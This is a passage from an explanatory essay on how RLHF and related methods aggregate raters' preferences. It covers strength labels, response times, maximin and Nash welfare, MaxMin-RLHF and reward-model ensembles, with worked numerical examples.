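Ge and colleagues ask each person one question in a random direction. In effect, they subtract the rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's and average these differences over everyone. If one rater answered every possible question, the differences that lean to one side of her weights would cancel those that lean to the other, so her average would point exactly along her weights. The length of that average would be the same for every rater (0.64 with two features). Averaging one answer from each of many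 raters therefore gives a fixed multiple of the population's average weights, which are all a developer needs to rank answers by average utility.

The number of people required grows in proportion to d/ε², where d is the number of features and ε is the allowed error. Doubling the number of features doubles the number of people required, and halving the allowed error quadruples it.

The two theorems are consistent because they allow different populations. In Shirali and colleagues' proof, some people care a hundred times as much and the rest of the population doesn't care at all. Ge and colleagues exclude both kinds of people by giving everyone weights of the same length. Much like variance normalisation, this assumes how one person's strength of feeling compares with another's. If the 40 percent in the example cared three times as much about everything, they would still give the same answers,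 and the method would still count them once.

The theorem also holds when choices follow the logistic curve. In Ge and colleagues' model, strength shows up in trade-offs between features and noise only makes it harder to see, whereas in Gölz and colleagues' model, inconsistency in raters' choices is the only evidence of strength.

### What a second comparison adds

An average can hide how unequally people fare. Suppose half of all raters love warmth, half hate it with equal force, and nobody cares about detail. Every question then splits the raters evenly. The same happens if half love detail, half hate it, and nobody cares about warmth. With only one comparison per person, we can't distinguish these two populations. Yet a very warm answer would delight half of the first population and annoy the other half, while its warmth wouldn't matter to anyone in the second.

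Asking each rater two questions can show whether warmth or detail divides people. The first is whether they would accept an answer with much more warmth and slightly more detail, and the second is whether they would accept one with much more warmth and slightly less detail. If warmth divides people, each rater accepts both answers or rejects both, but if detail divides them, each rater accepts one and rejects the other.

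A single graded question also works. If raters can say whether they *strongly* prefer the warmer answer, half will do so if they differ over warmth, and none will if they differ over detail. Ge and colleagues prove that either two ordinary comparisons or one graded comparison per person can reveal the entire distribution of weights, not just its average and spread, though the graded version may fail for a few thresholds of "strongly". But estimating finer details takes far more people. For fourth-order statistics, the number of people their guarantee requires grows roughly as d² with four comparisons each, but as d¹⁴ with two.

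Repeated choices help even if we know nothing about features. In the population where a 20 percent minority loved A, suppose each rater compares A with two different answers like B. If each rater's choices are independent given her utilities, 31 percent of raters pick A both times, compared with 25 percent if everyone were indifferent. The 6-point difference shows that raters are divided about A, but it would also appear if the passionate minority hated A and everyone else mildly liked it. A third comparison per rater can distinguish these cases, because 24 percent of raters pick A all three times if the minority loves it and 19 percent do if the minority hates it.

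AI developers often lose this information because they don't record which choices came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of choices by the same rater to estimate how widely strengths vary, and correct DPO for the flattening of the curve. In a simulation with three groups of raters, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise between them, while the corrected version favoured the answers with the highest average utility. The correction is approximate, and it worked better when they made it stronger than their theory suggested.

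They also found an exact method for developers who know which types of rater exist and can have every type judge every pair. It uses only the cases in which all types agree. In the original five-person example, with β = 1, the probability that all five pick A, divided by the probability that all five pick B, is

e^(1 + 1 + 1 − 10 − 10) = e^(−17)

The exponent is exactly the difference in social utility between A and B. All five would pick B about once in 51 rounds and A about once in 1.2 billion, so the ratio can't realistically be estimated in this case. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss of this kind that trains the system directly and finds the right behaviour must ignore every disagreement. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores.

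The method did help when preferences were less extreme. Shirali and colleagues trained versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B language model on labels from simulated raters who liked long, short or medium-length texts. Reward models agreed with the true average in 89.6 percent of test cases when trained on ordinary anonymous labels, and in 93.9 percent when trained on unanimous labels. For DPO, the figures were 67.4 and 71.7 percent.

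### Asking raters how much better an answer is

Some developers ask raters directly how strong their preferences are. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five raters judge each pair of answers and say whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other, giving a strength m of 1, 2 or 3. Raters couldn't call the answers equally good.

Let s be the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training minimises −log σ(s), which ignores m. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three ways in which developers have added it:

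- **Margin loss:** −log σ(s − m). Meta tried this for its Llama 2 models, with margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for "significantly", plainly, "slightly" and "negligibly" better.
- **Scaled loss:** −m · log σ(s). Wang and colleagues introduced this version, which is equivalent to repeating a label two or three times if the preference is strong.
- **Soft labels:** −p · log σ(s) − (1 − p) · log σ(−s). Here p might be 0.95 for the strongest preference, then 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65.

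Suppose the preferred answer leads by s = 1. The ordinary loss is 0.31, whatever the label. For "slightly better", the margin loss is 0.69 and the scaled loss is 0.31. For "much better", those losses rise to 2.13 and 0.94. Both methods therefore give strong preferences more influence on training, but they treat disagreement very differently.

Suppose persons 1 to 3 call A slightly better than B, and persons 4 and 5 call B much better than A. If training uses all five labels separately, the best-fitting scores are:

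| Loss | A's score minus B's | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.41 | A |
| Margin | +0.40 | A |
| Scaled | −0.69 | B |
| Soft labels | −0.12 | B |

The scaled loss weights each vote by its reported strength, so A gets 3 × 1 = 3 votes and B gets 2 × 3 = 6. The margin loss sets a larger target lead for strong preferences, but each label's pull on the scores can never exceed 1, however large its margin. In this example, each of the two strong labels has a pull of 0.97 and each of the three weak ones 0.65, and A, the majority's choice, still wins. Adding margins to give intense minorities more weight may therefore have almost no effect.

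In practice, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar labels for each pair before training. In this example, that would leave three labels of "slightly better" for A and drop the two people with strong preferences as outliers, so A would win under every loss. They also dropped 10 percent of pairs because the labels were too far apart, and 22 percent because the average was close to zero. These steps raised a standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, from 0.49 to 0.88. The procedure makes sense if the raters are estimating one true quality, but if they want different things, it removes the disagreements in which strength matters most.

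Afsharrad and colleagues object that margins, multipliers and soft labels all rely on numbers that someone has to pick by hand. Their alternative, ordinal regression, learns from the data where "slightly better" ends and "better" begins. It places boundaries ζ along the line of possible score differences, and the probability of label k is

σ(ζₖ − s) − σ(ζₖ₋₁ − s)

where s is now A's score minus B's. If "A slightly better" covers differences from 0 to 1.5, "A better" from 1.5 to 3 and "A much better" everything above 3, then for s = 1 the probabilities of these labels are 35, 26 and 12 percent. In the remaining 27 percent of cases, the rater prefers B. With the same boundaries mirrored for B, the five labels above give a best-fitting difference of −0.80, so B wins. But the boundaries are the same for everyone, so a rater who says "much better" freely still gets more influence than one who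 rarely does.

Strength labels have improved results on benchmarks by modest amounts. RewardBench tests reward models on 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Wang and colleagues trained reward models in two ways, some directly from a language model and some from a model that could already predict ratings of helpfulness:

| Loss | Trained directly | Starting from a helpfulness model |
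|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Afsharrad and colleagues report that ordinal regression matched or beat the hand-tuned methods across several benchmarks and predicted held-out labels to within one step about 85 percent of the time. But RewardBench treats one answer to each prompt as correct. A higher score therefore shows that the labels helped a model recognise good answers, but not whether the model gave the right weight to people who wanted different things.

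### Does "much better" mean that the rater cares more?

A rater who calls one answer much better is judging the answers and may have nothing at stake herself. Someone hired to compare two explanations of a tax rule can see that one is far clearer even if she will never use either. A person who depends on the rule may notice only a small difference, but that difference could cost her money.

Wang and colleagues' data fit the idea that the labels measure a gap in quality. Their raters also scored each answer separately for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and the combined strength labels correlated at 0.90 with the difference between these scores. The difference was 3 or 4 points for 93 percent of strong preferences. Nobody asked the raters what they had at stake, so the data don't rule out a connection between that and the labels.

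If a label measures quality, multiplying the loss by it gives more weight to clear cases, which is a sensible way to learn from noisy judges. To use the label to weight people's interests, a developer would have to assume that those who see the biggest gaps in quality also have the most to gain or lose. The graded comparisons in Ge and colleagues' theorem need a similar assumption, that "strongly" means the same amount of utility for everyone.

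### Response times

The time a rater takes to choose may also signal strength of preference, because people tend to decide faster when one option is much better for them. Psychologists often describe this with the drift–diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence about the two options until the balance favours either one by an amount c. The evidence drifts towards the preferred option at a rate v proportional to the person's strength of preference. In suitable units, the person picks the preferred option with probability σ(2cv) and takes an average time of (c/v) · tanh(cv), where tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as cv grows.

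| Strength v, with c = 1 | Picks the preferred option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.20 |
| 10 | Practically 100% | 0.10 |

A person's choices are almost the same at a strength of 5 as at a strength of 10, but the average time taken to choose is half as long at 10. If the same person could face the same choice many times, one could take the share of choices for an option, subtract the share against it, and divide by the average time. The result is v/c, which keeps rising as strength grows.

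This works for one person at a time, but the problem returns when different people's choices are pooled. If the five people's strengths for A over B are 1, 1, 1, −10 and −10, with c = 1, averaging their individual results gives the correct −3.4. Dividing the group's difference in shares by its average time gives about +0.1, because people with weak preferences take longer and so get more weight. Developers would again have to know which choices came from the same person.

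Real response times also include the time raters spend reading two long answers, looking something up or taking a break. A cautious rater waits for more evidence before choosing, which raises c and makes her seem to care less than a hasty rater.

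## Who gains and who loses influence under each method?

A rule can serve a group well in total and still disappoint the same people every time. Suppose ten people choose one of three activities, X, Y or Z, every month for a year. Six have mild preferences and always like X best, with Y second in half of the months and Z second in the other half. Three always like Y best and care more than the six do. The tenth has an extreme preference for Z.

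| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six people with mild preferences (each) | 2 | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Lasting minority of three (each) | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| One person with an extreme preference | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Over the year, each group gets its favourite in this many months:

| | Majority voting | Borda's rule | Social utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild preferences | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Lasting minority | 0 | 6 | 6 |
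| Extreme preference | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The six are a majority, so X wins every majority vote. Under Borda's rule, Y beats X by 13 points to 12 in months when the six rank Y second, and X wins in the other months. Under social utility, Y also wins when the six rank it second, with 22 points against 13 for Z and 12 for X, and Z wins with 19 in the other months. The six never get their favourite under social utility, but they always get their second choice, so each of them loses one point a month.

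Borda's rule helps the minority only because the majority sometimes ranks Y second. If the six majority voters always ranked Y last, the minority would never win. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support, so it pushes down options that divide people. The rule therefore does little for a minority whose preferred options the majority dislikes.

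Social utility helps the minority only because its members have strong preferences. If their utilities were a tenth as large, they would lose every month under this method too. If Z were worth more than 19 to the tenth person, she would win every month, making her a small-scale version of the utility monster. Following one randomly drawn ballot each month would give the three groups about seven, four and one of the twelve months, however strongly anyone felt.

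### Weighting votes by stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that a person's power over a decision should be proportional to her stake in it. They also showed that weighting votes by stakes maximises total utility. Their principle fits what most people already accept, which is that a town's residents vote on its bus routes and people elsewhere, who have nothing at stake, do not. Equal votes among the residents are right when their stakes are about equal. But if a new road would run past three houses and hardly affect anyone else, the people in those houses should have more influence than their neighbours.

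A stake in this sense may not match how strongly someone feels, because a person can have a lot to lose without knowing it. The town can also estimate stakes from circumstances, such as distance from the road, which are harder to exaggerate than feelings.

The main objection is that someone must judge the stakes, and that person may end up making the decision. Suppose the group votes between X and Y in a month when the six rank Y second. If the six and the tenth person each have a weight of 1, Y wins when each member of the minority has a weight above 1.67. An official choosing between 1.5 and 2 for the minority's weight therefore decides whether X or Y wins. If the group settles the weights by an equal vote instead, the six can give everyone a weight of 1 and keep winning every month. Fixed rules, such as extra votes for anyone who lives on the street, leave less room for this, but they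 miss people whose stakes are unusual.

### Favouring the worse-off

Neither equal votes nor sums of utility give extra weight to people who are doing badly. For example, one policy might give everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal, so a group that ranks options by social utility is indifferent between the two policies.

A group could instead compare policies by the utility of the person who fares worst. Under this standard, called maximin, the equal policy wins because its lowest utility is 2, compared with 1 for the other policy. The group could also compare the product of everyone's utilities, called Nash welfare after the mathematician John Nash. The equal policy wins again, with a product of 4 compared with 3.

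An equal policy can win under maximin with a lower sum than it would need under the product. If the equal policy gave everyone only 1.8, its sum would be lower than the unequal policy's, but it would still rank first under both standards. At 1.5 each, the unequal policy would rank first under the product (3 against 2.25), and the equal one would rank first only under maximin. Under maximin, a policy that gave everyone 1.01 would even rank above one that left one person at 1 and raised all the others to 100.

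The two standards also need different information. Maximin requires comparing how well off different people are. The product doesn't need a common unit, because multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies both products by ten. It does need a meaningful zero, because adding 10 to everyone's utilities changes the products to 144 and 143, and the preference for equality nearly disappears.

In the five-person example, both standards choose B, because A is worth nothing to persons 4 and 5 and C is worth nothing to persons 1 to 3. They still choose B when the utilities of persons 4 and 5 are divided by ten, although A then has the larger sum of utilities.

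How often the choice of standard matters depends on the decisions a group faces. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in strategic games, includes Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way and both suffer if neither does. In this game, the sum often ranks mutual cooperation equal to an outcome in which only one player gives way, while maximin and the product select only mutual cooperation. Across all the games, the three standards largely selected the same outcomes.

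*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) gives an example from simulated learners that gather apples. In one game, the training method with the largest total harvest produced 1,405 apples and a Nash welfare of 65. The method with the highest Nash welfare, 270, divided the harvest much more evenly and produced 1,353 apples, a drop of less than 4 percent. In another game, however, choosing by Nash welfare made the learners equal by making them produce less.

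### Training an AI system for its worst-served group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies maximin to groups of raters. The method requires a record of which choices came from the same person, because single anonymous comparisons can't show how unequally people fare. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts her choices. It then refits each reward model to its own raters, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. In the final stage, each training step optimizes for whichever group currently has the lowest average score.

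They first showed what a single reward model does to a minority. Two groups of simulated raters wanted different kinds of answers, and the table shows how often the model predicted each group's choices correctly:

| Majority to minority | Correct for the majority | Correct for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

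With a majority of only two to one, the model already predicts the minority's choices worse than a coin toss would.

They then trained Tulu2-7B, a small language model, and measured how often each group would prefer its answers to those of the original model. On one dataset, MaxMin-RLHF trained on equally large groups won 57.5 percent of comparisons for one group and 60 percent for the other. Ordinary training on equally large groups won 56 and 52 percent. Ordinary training with a ten-to-one majority won 55.1 percent for the majority and 45.1 percent for the minority, but comparing this with MaxMin-RLHF is less fair because the group sizes differ. Across three datasets, MaxMin-RLHF's advantage over ordinary training on equal groups ranged from about 1 to 8 points. GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the results, on only 50 test prompts.

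A later test was less favourable. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to be helpful, harmless and humorous, treating the three standards as the groups. Their own method trains a separate model for each standard and combines the models' probabilities, with weights that aim to raise the lowest score. The table gives each method's lowest win rate across the three standards, again with GPT models as judges:

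| Method | Weak penalty for leaving the original model | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mix of three separately trained models | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% |

MaxMin-RLHF is designed to raise the lowest score, but on helpfulness it lost to the original model more often than it won. Errors in the reward models may explain this, since the system was trained on their scores, and the GPT judges' ratings may have differed from those scores.

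Maximin also depends on how the scores are scaled. If one reward model scores every answer lower than the others do, its score is always the minimum, and the other groups have no influence. Developers therefore rescale the scores first, often by variance normalisation, so they still have to decide how people's scales compare, as they do when summing scores.

A developer can also choose something between the average and the minimum. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, describe a formula by Park and colleagues that covers the whole range:

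(1/α) · log(average of e^(αu))

The aggregate approaches the average utility as α approaches zero, and the minimum as α becomes very negative. For utilities of 3 and 1, these limits are 2 and 1, and the aggregate is 1.57 at α = −1. The APPA method instead weights each group separately, giving a group more weight if it fared badly in earlier rounds. If two groups have past scores of 0.6 and 0.7, the first gets 73 percent of the weight and the second gets 27 percent.

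In tests on public-opinion surveys with three small models, APPA improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28 percent over averaging. In most tests, it also had a higher overall score than the method that uses the minimum. The scores measured how closely a system's answers matched another model's prediction of each group's opinions, so the tests didn't show whether people in those groups would be more satisfied.

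*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) instead proposes that each group should do nearly as well as it would under the mix of answers that suits it best, even when groups overlap. Each group is compared only with its own best result, so nobody has to decide which group is worst off. But conflicts between groups limit what any system can guarantee. If ten groups each want a different answer and see no value in the others, picking among the ten answers with equal probability gives each group an average of a tenth of its best result, and no other set of probabilities gives every group more.

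### Which rules do people use when they choose for others?

In *Interpreting the Will of the People*, Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021) asked 405 students in Zurich to choose on behalf of groups of five online workers, all strangers to them. Each option was a way of dividing five tasks, such as labelling images or filtering hate speech, among the workers. The students saw how each worker ranked the options, but the options appeared only as symbols, so the students couldn't favour tasks they approved of. They gained nothing from the choice. One student in four had a real group, whose rankings appeared unlabelled among the cases.

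One of the 17 main cases has the same rankings as the five-person example once its options are relabeled to match. With those labels, 13 percent of the students chose A, which beats both other options in majority votes, and 86 percent chose B.

To find out which rule each student was following, Ambuehl and Bernheim considered rules that give 1 point for a first place, s for the middle place and 0 for a last place. When s is 0, only first places count. When s is ½, the rule is Borda's, and when s is 1, the option with the fewest last places wins. In the five-person example, A gets 3 points and B gets 2 + 3s, so B wins if s is above ⅓. Other cases have different thresholds, so a student's choices across the cases narrow down their s. Ambuehl and Bernheim also included majority voting and several runoff rules in the comparison.

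For 62.5 percent of the students, the best match was a value of s above ½, meaning they gave more weight to sparing someone a last choice than to giving someone a first choice. Fewer than 5 percent followed majority voting, or 10.6 percent counting every rule that selects a Condorcet winner when there is one. Only 1 percent considered first places alone. The two most common rules were Borda's and one close to minimising last places, which together accounted for 30 to 40 percent of the students. The fit was good, with 42 percent of the students matching their assigned rule in all 17 cases.

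Another part of the experiment tested whether the students used a third option to judge the other two. Three workers ranked the options B, A, C, one ranked them A, B, C and one ranked them A, C, B. A majority of the workers preferred B to A, but 63 percent of the students chose A, which no worker ranked last. When C was no longer available but still appeared in the rankings, 57 percent chose A. When C was also removed from the rankings, fewer than 1 percent chose A. No worker's preference between A and B had changed, so most students violated independence of irrelevant alternatives.

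Some of this was probably an attempt to infer how strongly people held their preferences. Students who thought a second choice was worth nearly as much to people as a first choice tended to have a higher s, though the link was clear only when the options were donations to political parties. The share of students with s above ½ was also 13.6 percentage points lower for those donations than for the work tasks. Results were similar among 805 Americans and 712 Swedes who allocated money to charities.

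The study can't show that people would reject adding up strengths of preference, because the choosers saw only rankings. They were also outsiders with nothing at stake, and a member of the majority might feel differently about a compromise that leaves her worse off. A revised version, *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes*, notes that the principles that make manipulation hard tend to produce outcomes that people dislike.

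### Who is asked?

All of these rules count only the people who take part. If the raters who train an AI system differ from its users, even a fair rule can give the users something they don't want. PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, widened the pool of raters by collecting feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on their own conversations with 21 language models.

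Raters also disagree for reasons that more careful work wouldn't remove. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traced most disagreements in two datasets of comparisons to unclear requests or different tastes in style. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) give the example of a tired user who asks for health advice. One rater wants the most accurate answer, another wants the system to recommend a doctor, and a third wants it to avoid alarming the user. Raters who are told to pick the better answer must decide for themselves which aim comes first. In two safety datasets, Buyl and colleagues found that raters had a great deal of this freedom and often used it arbitrarily.

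A small panel often includes no one who holds a minority view. If one person in ten objects to an answer, a random panel of three contains no objector 73 percent of the time, a panel of five 59 percent and a panel of ten 35 percent. A 2026 study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology found that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few for benchmarks, the tests that developers use to compare AI systems. Capturing the range of opinion generally takes more than ten, according to The Decoder's report on the study, *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*.

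The researchers simulated thousands of ways to divide a given number of ratings between items and raters, using five real datasets on subjects such as toxic comments and chatbot safety. About 1,000 ratings were often enough if the developer divided them well. Having many items with a few raters each works better for checking agreement with the majority, while having fewer items with many more raters each works better for measuring how opinions are spread. A developer who uses few raters per item therefore favours the majority even before choosing a voting rule.

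Reweighting can correct for a pool of raters that doesn't match the population. Suppose 80 of 100 raters are under 40, but only half of the users are. Each younger rater gets a weight of 50/80 = 0.625, and each older rater gets 50/20 = 2.5. If 70 percent of the younger raters and 20 percent of the older ones prefer answer A to answer B, A wins with 60 percent of the unweighted vote but loses with 45 percent of the weighted vote. Ambuehl and Bernheim adjusted their American sample this way, using 16 combinations of gender, race and party.

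Large weights make the result less precise. In this example, the 100 weighted raters are about as informative as 64 raters from a pool that already matched the users. The 20 older raters also have to represent all older users, including those who differ from them in ways nobody recorded. Even in a pool that matches the population, the majority can still outvote the same minority every time.

Matching the population also differs from maximising its total utility. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider what would happen if a developer gave slightly more weight to one rater's answer to one question. At the solution ordinary RLHF reaches, this would raise or lower total utility depending on the rater and question, and the effects average out to zero. If the weights already maximised total utility, each effect would be zero. Ordinary training therefore doesn't ensure that the most useful sources of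 feedback have enough weight.

### Several reward models in place of one

A developer can also avoid forcing disagreement into one set of scores by training several reward models and giving each a weight, as Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. For each pair of answers, the weighted share of models that favour one answer should match the share of raters who do. In the five-person example, no single set of scores can match every pairwise share exactly, but two models can if one ranks the answers A, B, C with a weight of 0.6 and the other ranks them B, C, A with a weight of 0.4.

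Finding an ensemble of models that exactly matches raters' shares is computationally hard in general, but a few models can match them approximately. If a developer could copy the preferences of 25 randomly chosen raters, the average squared error in the shares would be at most 1/(4 × 25) = 0.01, a typical gap of ten percentage points or less. The number of models required depends on the desired accuracy, not on the number of raters. In experiments, ensembles built by adding one model at a time to correct the remaining error matched raters' shares better than the best possible single reward model.

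The method doesn't require records of who made which choice. But different sets of rankings can produce the same pairwise shares, so an ensemble can match every share and still consist of views that no rater holds.

The developer must also decide how much dissent to keep. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove that a developer can drop models that disagree unusually often with the population and still approximately match the shares. This keeps out extreme views, but it may also exclude the views of a lasting minority, whose members may disagree unusually often with everyone else.

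Even a perfect ensemble does not settle which answer a user should receive. The system could pick a model at random in proportion to its weight. In the five-person example, it would answer A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, the same as if it had drawn one rater's ballot at random. It could let each user choose a model, which works for matters of taste but not when the answer affects other people, as with a request for help harassing someone. Or it could merge the models' answers into one, but someone would have to decide how much of each view to include.

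*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) makes that decision explicit. Each reward model in a jury is fitted to one person and ranks the possible answers, and a voting rule then picks the winner. The main version uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first places. Freedman chose this rule because exact copies of an answer don't split its support. In tests with simulated raters from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, changing the jury's members or the voting rule could substantially change which answer won.
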